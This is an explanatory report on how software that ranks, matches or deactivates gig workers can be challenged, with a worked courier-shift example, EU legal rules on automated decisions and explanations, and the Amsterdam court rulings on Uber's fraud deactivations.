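# How models that rank or assign workers can be made open to explanation, appeal and correction

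## What is decided when software ranks or assigns workers, and what can be challenged

An allocation model is software that scores, ranks or matches people to give out something limited, such as delivery shifts, taxi trips, job interviews or access to a platform where people find work. Couriers and ride-hailing drivers deal with these models every working day. Freelancers on online marketplaces and job applicants whose CVs are filtered by software also encounter them. A worker who loses out may want an explanation of why they got that result, in terms they can check. They may also want an appeal, in which someone with the power to change the decision reviews it. If the data or the rule turns out to be wrong, the worker needs a correction that addresses both the mistake and its effects, such as lost pay. European law gives some workers rights to explanation, appeal and correction.

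Platforms need algorithms to match clients with workers quickly and to supervise a large, scattered workforce, according to Eurofound's *Platform work* (2025), a dossier from the EU agency that studies working conditions. Workers often cannot see how these algorithms operate. Human Rights Watch (2025) examined seven large platforms in the United States and found that six use algorithms with opaque rules to assign jobs and set pay.

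### From a courier's record to a shift

In a simple example, six couriers, A to F, each want one of three evening shifts. The platform records each courier's reliability, which is the share of booked shifts they worked, and their average customer rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The model multiplies reliability by 60 and rating by 40, adds the results and ranks the couriers by the total. The top three get shifts, so the third-highest score is the cut-off.

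| Courier | Reliability | Rating | Score | Shift | Score after D's correction | Shift after D's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 93 | yes | 93 | yes |
| B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 90 | yes | 90 | yes |
| C | 0.90 | 0.80 | 86 | yes | 86 | no |
| D | 0.80 | 0.90 | 84 | no | 90 | yes |
| E | 0.80 | 0.80 | 80 | no | 80 | no |
| F | 0.70 | 0.85 | 76 | no | 76 | no |

A, B and C get the shifts. D misses the cut-off of 86 by two points and loses an evening's pay. D may also be at a disadvantage in the next round, since a courier without shifts cannot improve their numbers.

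The US delivery company DoorDash tested a similar score out of 100, with 35 points for completion rate, 30 for punctuality, 25 for acceptance rate and 10 for customer rating (DoorDash, *How Our Latest Pilot Aims to Make Our Rewards Program Even More Flexible*, 2024). A courier needed 60 points for the lowest of three reward levels and 75 for the highest. The current version adds a quality rate and the number of orders in the last 30 days (DoorDash, *Overall Dasher Rating*). Couriers at higher levels get priority for offers, including the best-paid ones. The scheme does not cap the number of couriers at the top level, but well-paid orders are limited, so the level is presumably worth less as more couriers reach it.

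### Ranking, matching and exclusion

The six couriers are ranked on one list with one cut-off. A matching model instead pairs workers with jobs and compares whole sets of pairs. Uber's *Matching riders with drivers* illustrates this with two riders and two cars. If each rider immediately gets the closest free car, one waits 2 minutes and the other 9. If the software waits a few seconds and considers both requests together, it finds a pairing in which each rider waits 4 minutes, which cuts the total from 11 minutes to 8. A driver can therefore be the closest to a rider and still not get the trip, because of where the other car and the other rider were rather than because of any personal score.

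One company can both rank and assign workers. In 2021, Italy's data protection authority found that the delivery company Foodinho scored riders to decide who got priority in booking time slots, and assigned orders through a system called Jarvis. A rider could do badly at either stage, and successfully challenging the slot ranking would not by itself have changed how Jarvis assigned orders.

Exclusion keeps a worker out of the ranking or matching altogether. Deactivation blocks a worker's account, temporarily or permanently, although Uber uses the word only for permanent blocks. Uber's *Understanding why drivers and delivery people can lose access to their accounts* lists expired documents and failed photo identity checks among the most common causes of lost access. A driver can also lose access for an average rating below the city's minimum, which Uber (2023), in slides for Minnesota, put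 at 4.5 for Minneapolis–Saint Paul. This is close to a yes-or-no decision about one person, because a driver at 4.4 falls short regardless of how other drivers are doing. The average covers the last 500 ratings, so changing a single rating from one star to five raises it by only 0.008, and a driver well below the minimum would have to contest many ratings to reach it.

### Three grounds for a challenge

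D worked 16 of 20 booked shifts, a reliability of 0.80, but an app failure caused two of the four absences. If the platform counts those two shifts as worked, D has 18 of 20, a reliability of 0.90 and a score of 90. D then ties with B, the cut-off rises to 90, and C loses their place although their score is still 86. This is called displacement, when one person loses a place because another person's score rose through a correction or an improvement. Correcting just one absence would also have displaced C, since 17 of 20 gives D 87 points.

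D's ground for challenge is wrong data. Even if D's record were accurate, D could still object that the rule gives attendance too much weight. If the weights were swapped, to 40 for reliability and 60 for rating, D would have 86 points and C would have 84, with the same records. D would then have to argue about what makes a good courier, which an attendance log can't settle.

A platform can also have an acceptable rule and fail to follow it. If the published weights are 60 and 40 but a software update has reversed them, C loses the shift to D by the same 84 to 86. C can accept the published rule and every number on file, and challenge only the calculation.

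Whether a complaint is about wrong data or a wrong rule depends on how terms are defined. The platform might tell D that an absence is any booked shift the courier did not work, whatever the cause. By that definition the record is correct, and D is objecting to a rule that holds couriers responsible for the platform's own breakdowns. D would then have no grounds for appeal if the process allowed only corrections to data.

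Challenges also differ in how much they demand of the platform. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) concentrate on challenges that hold decision-makers to principles they already accept, partly because they expect most disputes to end in negotiation rather than in court. Examples include challenges to wrong data or a misapplied rule. They also cover relevant evidence that the model did not use, and a problem specific to models that learn from past cases. Several such models can perform about equally well overall and still give different results for a particular person. If the platform has no good reason to prefer the model it chose, they argue, that difference gives the person a basis for contesting the result.

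An explanation of how a system reached a decision does not specifically show whether it followed the relevant rules, as *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) points out. To check whether a platform followed its own rule, a reviewer also needs the inputs, and the state of the world and software version at the time. For the evening shifts, the state of the world includes the number of shifts on offer and all six couriers' scores.

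### Contesting the last decision or changing the next one

D's objection is a contestation, a challenge to a decision on the ground that its data, its rule or the way the rule was applied was wrong. Recourse means the actions a person can take to get a better result from the same model in future. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) collects several definitions, one of which explicitly requires the model to stay fixed. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish recourse, which is meant to change a future decision, from contestation, which is meant to change a past one. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish them by whether the person accepts the decision as correct, as someone who asks for recourse does.

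If the platform tells workers to "miss fewer shifts," that may be good advice for F, but it blames D for the app's failure.

Recourse usually starts from a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how the person's data would have had to differ for the result to change. The platform could truthfully tell D that a rating of 0.96 would have brought a shift, since D would then have scored 86.4, but D would learn nothing from this about the two false absences. Huang and Grote make the same argument with a mortgage applicant whose bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. A counterfactual about that ratio would expose the mistake, but nothing guarantees that the bank will choose that one. They think it is easier and better for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is right. In D's case, a list of the twenty booked shifts with the four absences marked would be enough.

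### Why a place on a list is harder to contest

A bank that lends to everyone above a fixed score can correct one applicant's file without affecting the others. Places on a shift list are limited, so correcting one worker's score can take a place from another. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) starts from the fact that giving to one person leaves less for the rest. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) explains that the cut-off moves when other people's scores move, even if the scoring model stays the same.

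So D could lose a shift because of a mistake in another worker's record. Suppose C worked 17 of 20 shifts but the platform recorded 18. C's true score would be 83, and D would have won the shift with the original score of 84. Even a complete and accurate explanation of D's own score would not reveal the mistake. D would need C's attendance record, which C has good reason to keep from a competitor.

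The couriers can at least dispute a list and a date, but a freelancer on a marketplace may notice only that invitations have stopped. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) gives several possible causes: clients want something else, demand has fallen, the worker's profile has changed, or the platform has intervened. These can look identical to the worker. Wang suggests that platforms keep records linking changes in ranking or eligibility to dates, job categories and the work available at the time.

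Some doctors applying for specialty training posts in the UK were in C's position in 2018. That May, the Royal College of Physicians (2018) announced that it had ranked them wrongly and would have to run the offers process again. Someone had copied interview marks between spreadsheets with different formats, which mixed up the marks from different interview stations, according to National Health Executive's *Junior doctor jobs offers withdrawn after admin blunder* (2018). The college blamed human error and cleared its IT systems, but software that misread a column would produce the same kind of wrong ranking. Doctors lost offers they already held. Three weeks later those doctors had posts, and 39 others who had received nothing in the first round had offers, according to National Health Executive's *Junior doctor job offers reissued following admin error* (2018). The posts offered in the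 second round may not have been the ones doctors were first offered.

A platform with three shifts to fill tonight has less room to correct a mistake. If it corrects D's record before the shift starts and gives D the place, C loses an evening's work without having done anything wrong. If it corrects the record afterwards, D has already missed the shift, so the remedy has to be money, which takes nothing from C, or a later shift.

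### Why platforms hold information back

Preventing fraud is one reason platforms withhold information that workers want, and few people would dispute it. A fraudster who learns which signal exposed the scheme can avoid it next time. Uber lists fake accounts, deliberately lengthened trips and GPS manipulation among its grounds for deactivation. It promises to give specific reasons except where doing so would put other users at risk.

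Once workers know that a measure counts, some will find legal ways to raise it without doing the job any better. Wang notes that EU rules requiring platforms to disclose their main ranking criteria also let them withhold details that would help people manipulate the results. Huang and Grote add that people who already have advantages tend to be better at gaming measures, so disclosure could widen existing inequalities.

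Customers also have an interest in privacy. Uber waits seven days before adding a rider's rating to the driver's average, citing privacy and security. If the average changed right after a trip, the driver could often work out which rider had caused the change.

Reviews also cost money. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that answering every piece of new evidence could be a burden, and that letting people query a model may expose proprietary information. They reply that an organisation unable to support challenges should ask whether it ought to automate the decision at all. Uber's *Putting Fairness in the Driver's Seat* (2026) presents the company as already doing much of this. It describes deactivations as rare, says Uber's systems help to remove complaints that customers make only to get a refund, and promises that a person evaluates every appeal. It gives no figures to support these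 claims.

How strong these reasons are depends on what the worker wants to see. D's attendance list identifies no customer and would not help anyone cheat. Disclosing the weights in the formula is more debatable, but DoorDash published the weights in its pilot and shows couriers a breakdown of their points in the app, so a platform can evidently reveal much of a scoring rule and stay in business. The case for secrecy is much stronger for fraud signals, individual customers' ratings and other workers' files, even though D would need C's file to check that the cut-off of 86 was right.

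## What European and other legislation requires

D can already demand the attendance list anywhere in the EU, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The company must also correct mistakes in that data. The GDPR has applied since 2018 and binds platforms directly. The Platform Work Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) adds more specific duties on explanation, review and compensation. But a courier can rely on those only once their country has written them into national law, and most countries missed the deadline of 2 December 2026.

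### The GDPR on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions, in which no human has a real part, when they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, legislation authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must let the person bring in a human, state their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

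These rules require a platform that automates its shift list to have someone who can open D's case, read D's account of the app failure and change the result.

A lot depends on the word "solely", because a platform could have an employee click "approve" under every list and then argue that a human decided. In its 2025 draft guidance on human intervention, the Dutch data protection authority expects the intervention to be more than symbolic. An employee with too little time or an unclear screen may simply follow the software. In 2026 the authority added draft guidance on explaining automated decisions.

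One company can also produce the score while another makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. In case C-634/21, decided in December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation, since the bank usually couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have had to. By the same reasoning, a firm that scores CVs would owe applicants an explanation if the employers it works for rarely look below its top ten. The rule probably doesn't apply if a recruiter reads every application and often departs from the ranking.

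The Court ruled on what an explanation must contain in case C-203/22, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer could demand an account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The words "actually applied" require the explanation to name what produced the decision, so a plausible reason that played no part in it would not meet the duty.

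The Court added that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Huang and Grote warned that such a counterfactual explanation may not reveal a mistake in the record. D is better off also asking for the attendance data, which Article 15 covers too.

Dun & Bradstreet had refused to disclose more, citing trade secrets. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in the individual case. The same applies when the information contains other people's data. If one worker suspects a mistake in another's record, a judge could therefore arguably examine that record without showing it to the worker who raised the concern.

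### What the Platform Work Directive asks of platforms

The directive's rules on algorithms, in Articles 7 to 11, protect self-employed workers as well as employees, with one exception in Article 11. They also cover more decisions than Article 22 of the GDPR, because most of them apply even when software only supports a decision. Those rules would still cover D's case if a dispatcher picked couriers from a ranked list.

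A platform may not use automated systems to process data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work. It may not predict whether workers will organise or take collective action, or infer their health, ethnicity, migration status or union membership. It also may not establish someone's identity by searching a biometric database. The photo checks that Uber lists among the common causes of lost access are probably still allowed, provided that they only compare a driver with the driver's own stored picture.

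Platforms must assess the data protection risks of their systems, ask workers and their representatives for their views, and give those representatives the assessment. They must also tell workers which automated systems they use, what data these systems use, the main parameters and their relative importance, and how a worker's behaviour affects the results. For the evening shifts, the platform must disclose that the model uses reliability and rating and that reliability counts for more. It is less clear whether the platform must publish the exact weights of 60 and 40.

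Each worker gets a short version of this information by the first working day and again before any change that affects working conditions. Workers can also ask for a detailed version. Workers' representatives get the detailed version before the platform starts using a system. Applicants to the platform get a short version before recruitment begins. Article 9 contains no express exception for trade secrets or fraud signals, but the phrase "main parameters" lets platforms leave some things out.

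The directive also requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years, how individual decisions affect workers, and to involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. The staff responsible must have the training and authority to override the software, and the directive protects them from dismissal or other retaliation for doing their job. If they find a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed someone's rights, the platform must act, which can mean changing the system or switching it off.

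Under the directive, only a human may restrict, suspend or terminate an account, or take any other decision that is equally harmful. Ranking and job assignment can otherwise remain automatic. A courier who has gone weeks without a shift might argue that the ranking has become as harmful as a suspension, but the directive leaves that question to the courts.

| Duty | Ranking and job assignment | Restricting, suspending or terminating an account |
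|---|---|---|
| Tell workers the main parameters and their relative importance | yes | yes |
| Have a human take the decision | only if the harm is equivalent | yes |
| Explain the decision and provide a contact person | yes | yes |
| Give written reasons by the date the decision takes effect | only if it has similar effects or affects an essential aspect of the contract | yes |
| Review the decision on request and reply in writing within two weeks | yes | yes |
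| Correct a decision that infringes the worker's rights, or compensate | yes | yes |

Refusing to pay for completed work also triggers the duty to give written reasons.

### Courier D's complaint, with dates

Suppose D's country has copied the directive word for word. On Monday 11 January 2027 the platform publishes the list for the shifts on Friday 15 January, and D asks for an explanation the same day. The platform must give one "without undue delay" and provide a contact person who can discuss the facts. It probably doesn't have to give written reasons, since losing one evening's work hardly affects an essential aspect of the contract. On Wednesday 13 January the contact person shows D the four recorded absences. D recognises the two app failures among them and asks for a review. The platform has until 27 January, twelve days after the shift, to reply in writing.

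Article 11(3) gives the platform two weeks from "the adoption of the decision" to correct it. Read literally, that sets the deadline at 25 January, two days before the platform has to answer D. If D had found the mistake in February, the deadline would already have passed. A court may prefer to count the two weeks from the outcome of the review.

Either way the shift is over, so the platform must offer "adequate compensation", a term the directive does not define. One evening's pay is the obvious starting point, but D may also have missed shifts in other weeks because of a score of 84 instead of 90. The platform must also take steps to avoid repeating the error, for instance by no longer counting app failures as absences for any courier.

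If the platform instead works quickly and gives D the place on Thursday 14 January, C loses it. The directive has no rule for workers displaced in this way. C can ask for an explanation and a review, but the platform can accurately reply that C's 86 points now fall below the cut-off of 90. The platform has probably not infringed C's rights, in which case it owes C nothing under Article 11.

The platform has to correct a decision only if it infringes the worker's rights, and this also affects what D can achieve. D's strongest argument is that the data is wrong, because the GDPR requires accurate records. If D objects that the formula gives reliability too much weight, the platform must still review the decision and send a precise, substantiated reply, but D has no right to a different formula. This gives the platform a reason to define absences broadly, so that D's complaint counts as an objection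 to the rule rather than to the data.

Workers' representatives are better placed to dispute a rule. Platforms must inform and consult them on decisions likely to introduce these systems or change them substantially. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country must also pay for an expert to help the representatives, as long as the cost is proportionate. Representatives of self-employed couriers have fewer rights, which do not include this consultation.

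The directive is vague about who carries out the review. Article 11, headed "Human review", requires a contact person with the competence and authority to discuss and clarify the decision, but it doesn't require the reviewer to be someone other than the person who made the decision. A worker who can't resolve a dispute with the platform must have access to impartial dispute resolution outside it.

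A judge can order the platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information, with measures to protect it. This is a more direct route to C's file than Article 15 of the GDPR. The directive also prohibits platforms from punishing workers who complain. If a worker shows facts suggesting that the platform ended their contract for exercising these rights, the platform generally has to prove it had another reason. Data protection authorities enforce Articles 7 to 11 of the directive where data protection is concerned, and can impose fines up to the GDPR's limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

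Article 11 does not cover self-employed people who count as "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation on fairness between online platforms and businesses. Roughly, these are people who use an intermediary platform to sell goods or services to consumers as part of their own trade. A freelance plumber who finds households through a marketplace may be one. Whether a courier or driver is one depends on how the law classifies the platform, so a platform that wants to avoid Article 11 has a reason to describe itself as a mere intermediary.

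### Few countries met the deadline

Haász (2026), citing the news site EUobserver, reported on 4 December that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had implemented the Platform Work Directive on time. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of it, Haász wrote, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, had counted only Estonia, Italy and Slovakia as having met the deadline. Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, expected the main provisions of the Czech draft act to take effect on 1 January 2027.

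Other countries could take a long time to implement the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published draft legislation, and France's labour minister had said that the country would miss the deadline. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that unions also warn that some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws in the process. The directive forbids governments to use it as grounds for reducing the general level of protection that platform workers already have.

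On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to implement the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). The Commission can take countries that miss the deadline to the Court of Justice, which can fine them. Simet and Bacciarelli note that in 2025 the Court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive on whistleblowers.

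A fine on the government does not help D, because EU law does not normally let individuals enforce a directive against a private company before their country has implemented it. A courier in Berlin therefore still depends mainly on the GDPR and existing German law, while a courier in Milan can use the new rules. Still, Dutch courts applied the GDPR to Uber and the ride-hailing company Ola well before the directive, and Simet and Bacciarelli note that the Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 over automated decisions against drivers.

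### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

Article 22 itself may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital legislation. The current article gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with three exceptions. The Commission would reword this so that a company may take such decisions, but only under the same three conditions. It would also allow a company to treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise".

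The Commission argues that the change would provide legal certainty. If "necessary" meant that no human could have taken the decision, the contract exception would almost never apply, because a human could take nearly any decision given enough time. Business groups support the change for this reason. Its defenders can also point out that people would keep their rights to obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the result.

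Opponents think the change weakens Article 22 of the GDPR. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes it as a move away from a general ban to make automated decisions easier. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), from a European network of digital rights organisations, calls the article's structure a core element of the GDPR and welcomes signs in March that national governments would leave it unchanged.

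The reversed wording probably matters less than this dispute suggests. In the SCHUFA case the Court already read Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions, and a rule that allows automated decisions "only where" one of three conditions applies still prohibits the rest. The new test of necessity would change more. A platform that matches thousands of trips a minute can already argue that it needs software. A human dispatcher could fill three evening shifts in ten minutes, but under the Commission's wording that would no longer count against automating the task. The same is true of shortlisting job applicants. The change would affect deactivated platform workers less, because the Platform Work Directive separately requires a human to decide, at least where a country has implemented it. It is reasonable to clarify what "necessary" means, but completely ignoring whether a human could make the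 decision removes the most obvious way to test a company's claim that it needs automation.

The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, have partly reversed this change. The Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, again words the rule as a right, but its preamble still states that a company may automate a decision that a human could also have taken.

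The Omnibus would also affect access to data. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse requests from people who abuse the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A driver who asks for trip records to support a pay claim has such a purpose, and a platform might call the request abuse. The Council of the EU replaced this in the June draft with a test of abusive intention. But one of its examples is a request made "with the intention to adversely affect a judicial procedure", and a platform facing a lawsuit might try to use that to refuse requests too.

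Turki (2026) points out in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers. Turki reports on a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the proposed Omnibus weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. The Omnibus would also repeal at least parts of the 2019 regulation on platforms and businesses, which gives self-employed people outside Article 11 some rights to be given reasons and to complain. They could lose these rights without gaining those in Article 11.

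None of this is law yet. The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only when the European Parliament has its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a June draft from two parliamentary committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft. Parliament has since paused its talks because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, is split, according to the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*.

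### The AI Act, the UK and the ILO convention

The EU's AI Act gives job applicants outside platform work a right to an explanation, although they have no equivalent of the Platform Work Directive. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems include software that filters job applications, evaluates candidates, or allocates tasks on the basis of people's behaviour or characteristics. The person can demand a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also covers decisions in which a human had a real part. Article 86 does not provide a right to appeal or correction, and it applies only where other EU law does not already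 provide the same explanation.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In June the European Parliament approved changes to the act, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the changes as keeping the law's "main provisions and risk-based approach". They postpone the rules that classify and govern high-risk systems in employment to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its own date appears to stand, but a right concerning high-risk systems has little to apply to before the classification rules take effect. An applicant who relied on Article 86 before then would first have to establish that it already applied to the system.

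The UK has already loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company can take significant automated decisions on most of the legal grounds for using personal data, and the stricter conditions remain only for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The company must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The act treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", so clicking "approve" would not be enough there either. A British courier in D's position can still contest the lost shift, but has less basis for objecting to the automation of the list.

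Washington State and Australia have passed laws specifically on deactivation. On 12 June 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, adopted a broader treaty, Convention 193 on decent work in the platform economy. In *What will the new Convention on Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026), the campaign group Privacy International ranks the provisions on automated systems among the convention's most innovative, but finds some of the language on automated decisions vague and calls for stronger safeguards. The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and each will have to turn that language into duties precise enough for workers to enforce.

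## Court and regulator findings on deactivated drivers

Uber drivers have been trying to enforce the GDPR's rules on automated decisions since 2020, mostly in Amsterdam, where the company has its European headquarters. The Amsterdam courts ruled on deactivated drivers four times between 2021 and 2023, and in August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. Court cases are a good source on how a platform makes such decisions because each side has a reason to challenge the other's account. This requires both sides to contest the case, which did not really happen in either of the cases decided in 2021.

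### Four drivers accused of fraud

Uber deactivated three drivers from the UK and one from Lisbon for fraud and told them the decision was final. The allegations included irregular trips and the use of software to manipulate Uber's app, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). In October 2020, the British App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) went to the Amsterdam District Court on behalf of the UK drivers. The International Alliance of App-based Transport Workers represented the driver from Lisbon.

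The drivers argued that software had made the decisions to deactivate them. Uber replied that its software only raises a signal, which a specialised team investigates, and that two team members must agree before Uber deactivates anyone. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that in March 2021 the court relied on this explanation when it found that humans had played a meaningful part.

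According to *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021), the court accepted Uber's description of its team because the drivers had not contested it. In Dutch civil procedure, an uncontested statement counts as proven, so the judge had no reason to ask what the team had done in these four cases.

Because humans had decided to deactivate the four drivers, the court held that the drivers had no right to an explanation of the software's logic. But Uber had never told two of them what they were supposed to have done. The court still ordered Uber to give those two the personal data behind the decision so that they could check it, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*.

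### A default judgment for six others

In April 2021 the same court published a judgment in favour of six other drivers, five British and one Dutch. It ordered Uber to reinstate them within a week and pay them just under €99,000 in total. Uber faced a penalty of €5,000 for each day of delay, up to €50,000 (Computer Weekly, *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process*).

This judgment is weak evidence about Uber's software. Uber did not appear, so the court accepted the union's claim by default. In the passage that UK Human Rights Blog quotes, the court annuls decisions about alleged breaches of contract "and/or" alleged fraud "and/or" deactivation, without separating the six cases. Lawyers draft claims this way to cover every possibility, and the court seems to have adopted the claim unchanged. Uber said it would contest the judgment and had only just learned of the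 case, because the union's lawyers had not followed the proper procedure. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said bailiffs had served the summons at Uber's headquarters.

*Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (Hills, 2021) reports that Uber's app had detected attempts to log in to the account of one of the six, Abdifatah Abdalla, from two devices that were far apart. Uber accused him of sharing the account, which he denied. On 27 September 2020 it told him it was deactivating him because of "evidence indicating fraudulent application activity", but did not show him the evidence. Uber also informed Transport for London (TfL), which licenses the city's private hire drivers. On 13 October TfL told Abdalla that he was no longer fit to hold a licence, so he also lost his work with the rival apps Bolt and Kapten.

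Abdalla appealed against TfL's decision, and in April 2021 a London magistrates' court ordered TfL to restore his licence. The chairman of the bench criticised TfL for its willingness to accept what Uber had provided and concluded that "no investigation has taken place". TfL told Computer Weekly that it always asks for the evidence behind a dismissal and reviews it.

Even if Uber had reversed its decision in late October 2020, Abdalla would still have been without a licence. A platform that reports an accusation to a licensing authority has to report the correction too, or the worker can keep losing income because of the authority's decision.

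### The appeal and the test of symbolic review

The four drivers who lost in March 2021 appealed. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's decisions about three of them had been solely automated after all.

*Uber judgment*, an analysis by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes the process that Uber defended. Software called ERAF searches for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's risk team then make the final decision. Internal protocols require them to consider other facts besides the software's output, so on paper this is a real review.

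Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers in Kraków had, according to the judgment as quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. Nothing showed that they had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* recounts that the court also had no examples or figures for cases the team had decided based on a conversation with a driver after a temporary block. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the team's part to be much more than "a purely symbolic act".

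According to BDK Advokati, Uber stated in its privacy notice at the time that it used automated decision-making for purposes such as deactivating users found to have committed fraud. That is hard to reconcile with its claim that humans always made these decisions.

The remaining driver lost on this point. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, and the court thought the interview made actual human intervention plausible enough. This is a fairly low standard, because an employee can hold an interview after making up their mind, and the court did not need to establish that the conversation could have changed the result. News reports based on the claimants' press release, including TaxiPoint's, say that all four drivers won.

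The two courts heard much the same description of Uber's risk team but reached opposite conclusions, because the Court of Appeal expected Uber to back it up. A platform that wants to rely on human review therefore needs evidence from individual cases, not just a protocol telling employees to be thorough.

Uber said it was disappointed and maintained that humans had made these decisions. It added that the rulings concerned a few drivers it had deactivated between 2018 and 2020 in very specific circumstances.

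### What Uber had to disclose

The Court of Appeal ordered Uber to explain the automated decisions to the three drivers. In a commentary on the judgments, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) reports that the explanation had to cover the factors in the decision and their weights "at an aggregate level". For a fraud decision, this might mean telling a driver that the software considers sign-in locations, routes and cancelled trips, and saying which matters most.

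Uber objected that its anti-fraud methods were trade secrets and that disclosing them would help fraudsters avoid detection and help competitors copy the methods. According to BDK Advokati, the court rejected this because the exception Uber relied on limits the right to a copy of personal data, not the right to be told about automated decisions, and because Uber had not argued that a complete refusal to disclose was necessary and proportionate. Fountain Court Chambers, where a barrister had advised the drivers' lawyer, adds that the court found the refusal disproportionate to the harm that unexplained dismissals cause.

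Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) summarises the ruling as preventing companies from using trade secrets to withhold any information relevant to an explanation. Metikoš reads it more narrowly, as barring Uber from keeping everything secret but letting it protect its trade secrets by giving partial information. The narrower reading fits better with the EU Court of Justice's later ruling on Dun & Bradstreet, which left the balance between trade secrets and explanation to be decided case by case.

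Metikoš criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. ERAF may have flagged the driver whom Uber interviewed in the same way as the others, but Uber did not have to explain the software's role because a human had taken part. A company could therefore reduce the information it owes a driver by adding a short interview. Metikoš prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for an explanation even though the decision was not fully automated. The Platform Work Directive's duty to explain would also cover the interviewed driver in countries that have implemented it.

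### The penalty for non-compliance

On 5 October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had still not given two of the three drivers the explanation that the Court of Appeal had ordered. The court found Uber's explanation to the third driver sufficient, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023). By then Uber owed the drivers €584,000 in penalties, or €4,000 a day for 146 days, and would owe another €4,000 for every further day of delay.

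The fullest account of what Uber withheld is *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, by the drivers' union ADCU. The union writes that Uber gave the two drivers more information about the human review but none about the profiling, the factors or the logic of the software. Uber again argued that the decisions had not been automated. The judge refused to suspend or cap the penalty. She wrote that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid revealing how its business worked.

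What Uber told the drivers about the Kraków team, even if accurate, could not be a faithful explanation. A faithful explanation names what produced the decision, and the Court of Appeal had already found that the software produced it. Uber was in a fairly good position to give such an explanation. ERAF works with dozens of rules, so the company could presumably look up which ones a driver's trips had triggered. That would be harder with a model that had learned its own patterns from past fraud cases.

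### The fine of 2026

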